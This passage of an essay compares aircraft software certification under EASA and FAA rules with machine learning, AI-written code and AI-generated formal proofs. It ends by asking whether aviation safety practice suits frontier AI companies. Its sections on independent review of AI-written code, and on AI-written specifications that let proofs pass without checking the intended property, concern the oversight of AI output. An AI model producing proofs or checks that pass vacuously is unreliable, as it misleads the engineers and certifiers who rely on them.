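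An experienced fuel engineer would still be useful, but mainly for judging the data. A standard can require representative data, but someone has to know which situations the data should include, such as a steep turn with a nearly empty tank or a sensor stuck at a plausible reading.

### What regulators have issued

EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA began with individual projects. The table draws on Bezzecchi and colleagues, the EUROCAE page, a September summary by EASA (2026), and Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

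| Date | Document | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2021 | Statement of concerns from the joint SAE and EUROCAE group | Published |
| March 2024 | EASA guidance on AI that assists or cooperates with people | Published |
| 2024 | FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published |
| November 2025 | EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed in March; replies still pending in September |
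| June 2026 | EASA draft guidance on more autonomous AI and other training methods | Draft |
| 31 December 2026 (target) | ED-324, the joint group's standard for machine learning | Draft |

EASA's central idea is learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to the training of machine-learning models. Developers must show that their data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, test the model on data not used in training, and put a limit on how much worse it might perform on new inputs. They must also show that the model still works when moved from the powerful computers used for training to the small one on the aircraft. At first EASA will accept only networks at Level C or below, trained on the ground from labelled examples.

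The FAA learned from a real application at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company wanted a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. Collins chose this function partly because it was Level D, meaning a failure would be a minor problem. Collins described the network, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence it would accept.

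This was a favourable case because the old algorithm could presumably supply correct answers for as many test flights as Collins wanted. A network that detects runways in fog has no such source of correct answers, so people would have to label the pictures.

The joint standard was due in mid-2026 and covers only Levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A or B. EASA worried that it would come too late for its own rules. The FAA had a more basic objection, that the draft emphasised how developers build a model over evaluation of the finished one. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, and then show that the installed system meets them:

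- how closely its answers match known correct ones
- how it behaves outside its intended conditions as well as inside them
- how large its errors are likely to be on new inputs, and how sure the applicant can be of that figure
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover every valid input

This is close to what Rushby proposed for ordinary software, but it comes from a regulator that has accepted process evidence for decades. The FAA wants measurements when the process produces a set of weights, though it seems to trust process records when the result is code that somebody can read.

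Testing a neural network has the same limits as testing any other program. To be 99 percent confident that a network errs less than once in 100,000 uses, testers would need about 460,000 independent, realistic examples without an error, and the targets for Levels A and B are far stricter. EASA attributes its ban on Levels A and B to a lack of experience and accepted methods, but the number of examples needed also supports the ban.

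The technology behind a feature affects how much a test can show. If a tester knows that a formula has one threshold, a handful of tests around it reveals a lot about the inputs in between, but the same tests reveal much less about a neural network. Some people in the industry think the concern about neural networks is excessive. Ford, a speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", whatever technology produces it. This view is fair in that a wrong altitude matters to a pilot regardless of what kind of program supplied it.

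The early applications also rely on the crew. Collins's function only advises. A cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a contest at EASA's September conference, helps pilots compare options, and the company says the pilot still decides. Leaving the decision to the pilot is a sensible place to start, but the 737 MAX also relied on pilots to correct the software, and its makers misjudged how pilots would respond. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

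### Code that an AI wrote

An AI system can also write ordinary code that a person can read and trace to requirements. DO-178 works for this code as it does for any other, but people may not understand the code as well.

Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents leave "a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". Theorem, a company that builds verification tools, adds in *lf-lean* that human oversight becomes the bottleneck as models write code faster, because people can review only so much.

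A reviewer could ask the contractor who averaged two disagreeing fuel sensors why the code did that, and the contractor might reply that the requirements didn't cover the case, which would reveal the gap. If an AI wrote the line, no engineer made the choice, and the reviewer has to find the gap in code that may look tidy. Heimdahl and colleagues found that engineers also notice unrelated problems while doing routine work by hand, and engineers would do less of that work if AI wrote the code.

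Having a second AI review the first one's code would satisfy the wording of an independence rule better than its purpose. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by 27 people tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, and two copies of one model are probably more alike than two people are. In the longer run, it is also unclear where experienced reviewers will come from if people used to gain that experience by writing code themselves.

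None of this makes AI-written code worse than human code. The lone contractor on the C-130J, working without AI, wrote a program that matched neither its design nor its requirements. An AI reviewer could also compare every requirement with every line of code after each change, which no supplier would pay people to do.

EASA's principle is that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but does if people rely on that output unchecked. Developers already treat compilers in much the same way. The question for AI-written code is therefore who or what checks it.

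### Proof at a lower price

Mathematical proof is an attractive way to check AI-written code, because a small program called a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, whoever wrote it. If an AI produces invalid proofs along the way, the checker will reject them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and expects that developers will eventually stop looking at the code, as they have with compiler output.

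Until recently, proving code correct took too much work to be practical for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. By 2009, proving its 8,700 lines of code correct had taken 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day of expert work per line of code. At that rate, one of the 50,000-line units in Dassault's flight-control software would take about 115 person-years.

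In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proof text Claude wrote for one such project at a billion lines, 5,000 times as much as seL4 needed. No one could read that much text, but people don't need to if a sound proof checker has accepted the proof.

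The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude replaced these trials with proofs that 239 test programs do not crash on any input under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

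The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification says, whereas Claude's proofs show only that the test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Such a proof could succeed for fuel software that never opened the cross-feed valve.

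Even so, the results matter for aircraft. Dassault's engineers wanted a similar guarantee when they used proof to show that abnormal inputs couldn't disrupt the Falcon's flight controls. Claude's proofs also apply to compiled code, which Airbus's unit proofs didn't cover.

If proofs become easy to produce, certifiers could examine the product much more, as Rushby wants. A supplier's safety culture would then matter less for catching coding mistakes, since the checker's result for a given program would be the same whether the firm was careless or careful. People would still have to follow DO-333 and search for code that serves no requirement.

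### A valid proof of the wrong property

Making it easier to prove that code meets its requirements mostly strengthens a part of the process that already works. Few known incidents came from code that departed from its requirements. MCAS met its specification, so a proof of that would not have exposed the flaws in the specification itself.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains two ways a valid proof can mislead. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells this kind of analysis, so they have an interest in showing that experts are still necessary, but their examples are easy to check.

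One problem concerns the specification. Someone asked an AI system to translate a deliberately false algebraic statement into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, which the original had not said. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

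The same thing could happen to the fuel software. Suppose the formal specification requires the valve to open whenever the difference in fuel between the wings is below zero, but the program stores the difference as a number that is never negative. A program that never opens the valve would satisfy that requirement, and the checker would accept the proof.

A proof about a program can also mislead if its model, the mathematical description of the program, doesn't match the real code. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of the method Etcd uses, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd itself. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100 percent on grammar but only about 46 percent on matching the real code.

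Experienced engineers know how the fuel system in a particular aircraft's wing differs from the textbook one, but they may never have written those differences down. Working directly from compiled code, as Anthropic did, removes much of this problem, though the processor and the operating system still have to be modelled, and it doesn't help with the specification.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but considers this progress because writing down what a program should do is much faster than proving that the program does it. That seems right for most software, but it is less reassuring in aviation, where people have long been better at meeting requirements than at choosing them.

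Faster proof might help engineers a little in choosing what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that writing a formal model forces people to state their assumptions. Anyone writing one for the 777's motion-sensing unit would have had to decide whether the list of failed accelerometers survives a restart. If answering each question takes minutes instead of months, engineers can also ask many more, though they still have to think of the questions.

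### Companies that build general AI models

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, lack nearly everything that the rival explanations credit for airliner safety. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. They replace their models within months, while successive generations of airliner are a decade or two apart. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a general model before its release. The companies rely largely on safety cases and on voluntary frameworks, in which each company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it will add if it finds them. Several have also agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

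The researchers who have studied aircraft software were mostly not writing about these companies, but their arguments carry over, with different force.

Binding rules would give someone outside the company the power to refuse approval, which is one of the ways Graydon and Holloway thought a standard might work. A voluntary framework doesn't, because the company that wrote it can also change it. Binding rules might also keep out firms that aren't ready, as the approval process did with the C-130J's worst supplier.

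Writing a standard for machine learning is difficult because standards record lessons, and there are few so far. The joint SAE and EUROCAE group had published its concerns about machine learning by April 2021. More than five years later, it has a draft that covers neural networks at the two least demanding software levels that carry any objectives. If a committee worked on general models at that pace, its standard would describe systems that their makers had already retired.

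Stated safety goals suit a fast-moving technology better, since a company can change its methods as long as it can still justify its claims. Daw and Holloway recommend their Overarching Properties for this situation, where people don't yet agree on what is needed. But a safety case needs a defined use. The fire detector has one job in one cargo hold, and the FAA can ask whether a network's data cover every valid input. A general model accepts almost any text and may do almost any task, so neither the claim nor the test conditions have clear limits. The company also writes the safety case for a product it wants to sell, and the assessors may know far less about it.

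That gap in knowledge is the main reason to care about culture. If an engineer at one of these companies sees a model do something odd in a test and it never recurs, nobody outside will hear of it unless the engineer speaks up. Rules will always lag behind such a company, so its habits matter more than an aircraft maker's. Those habits are also under more strain because the companies are competing with each other. Rushby would prefer not to depend on culture even in aviation.

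The outside auditors resemble the FAA's designees, but designees usually have long experience with the kind of system they examine, and nobody has that with frontier models. Auditors hired by the company may also hesitate to displease it. At Boeing, an insider's question about MCAS's single sensor changed nothing, so it will matter whether an auditor can delay a release or only write a report.

Downer's account gives the best reason to doubt that aviation is a useful guide for AI. If airliners are safe because their designs barely change and millions of flights have exposed their weaknesses, developers of a technology that changes as quickly as AI can copy aviation's paperwork without achieving its safety. Popular AI models do collect experience much faster than aircraft, since vast numbers of people use the same model every day, and this will expose common faults within days or weeks. But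 it reveals much less about rare and disastrous faults, and the record starts again, at least in part, when a new model replaces the old one.
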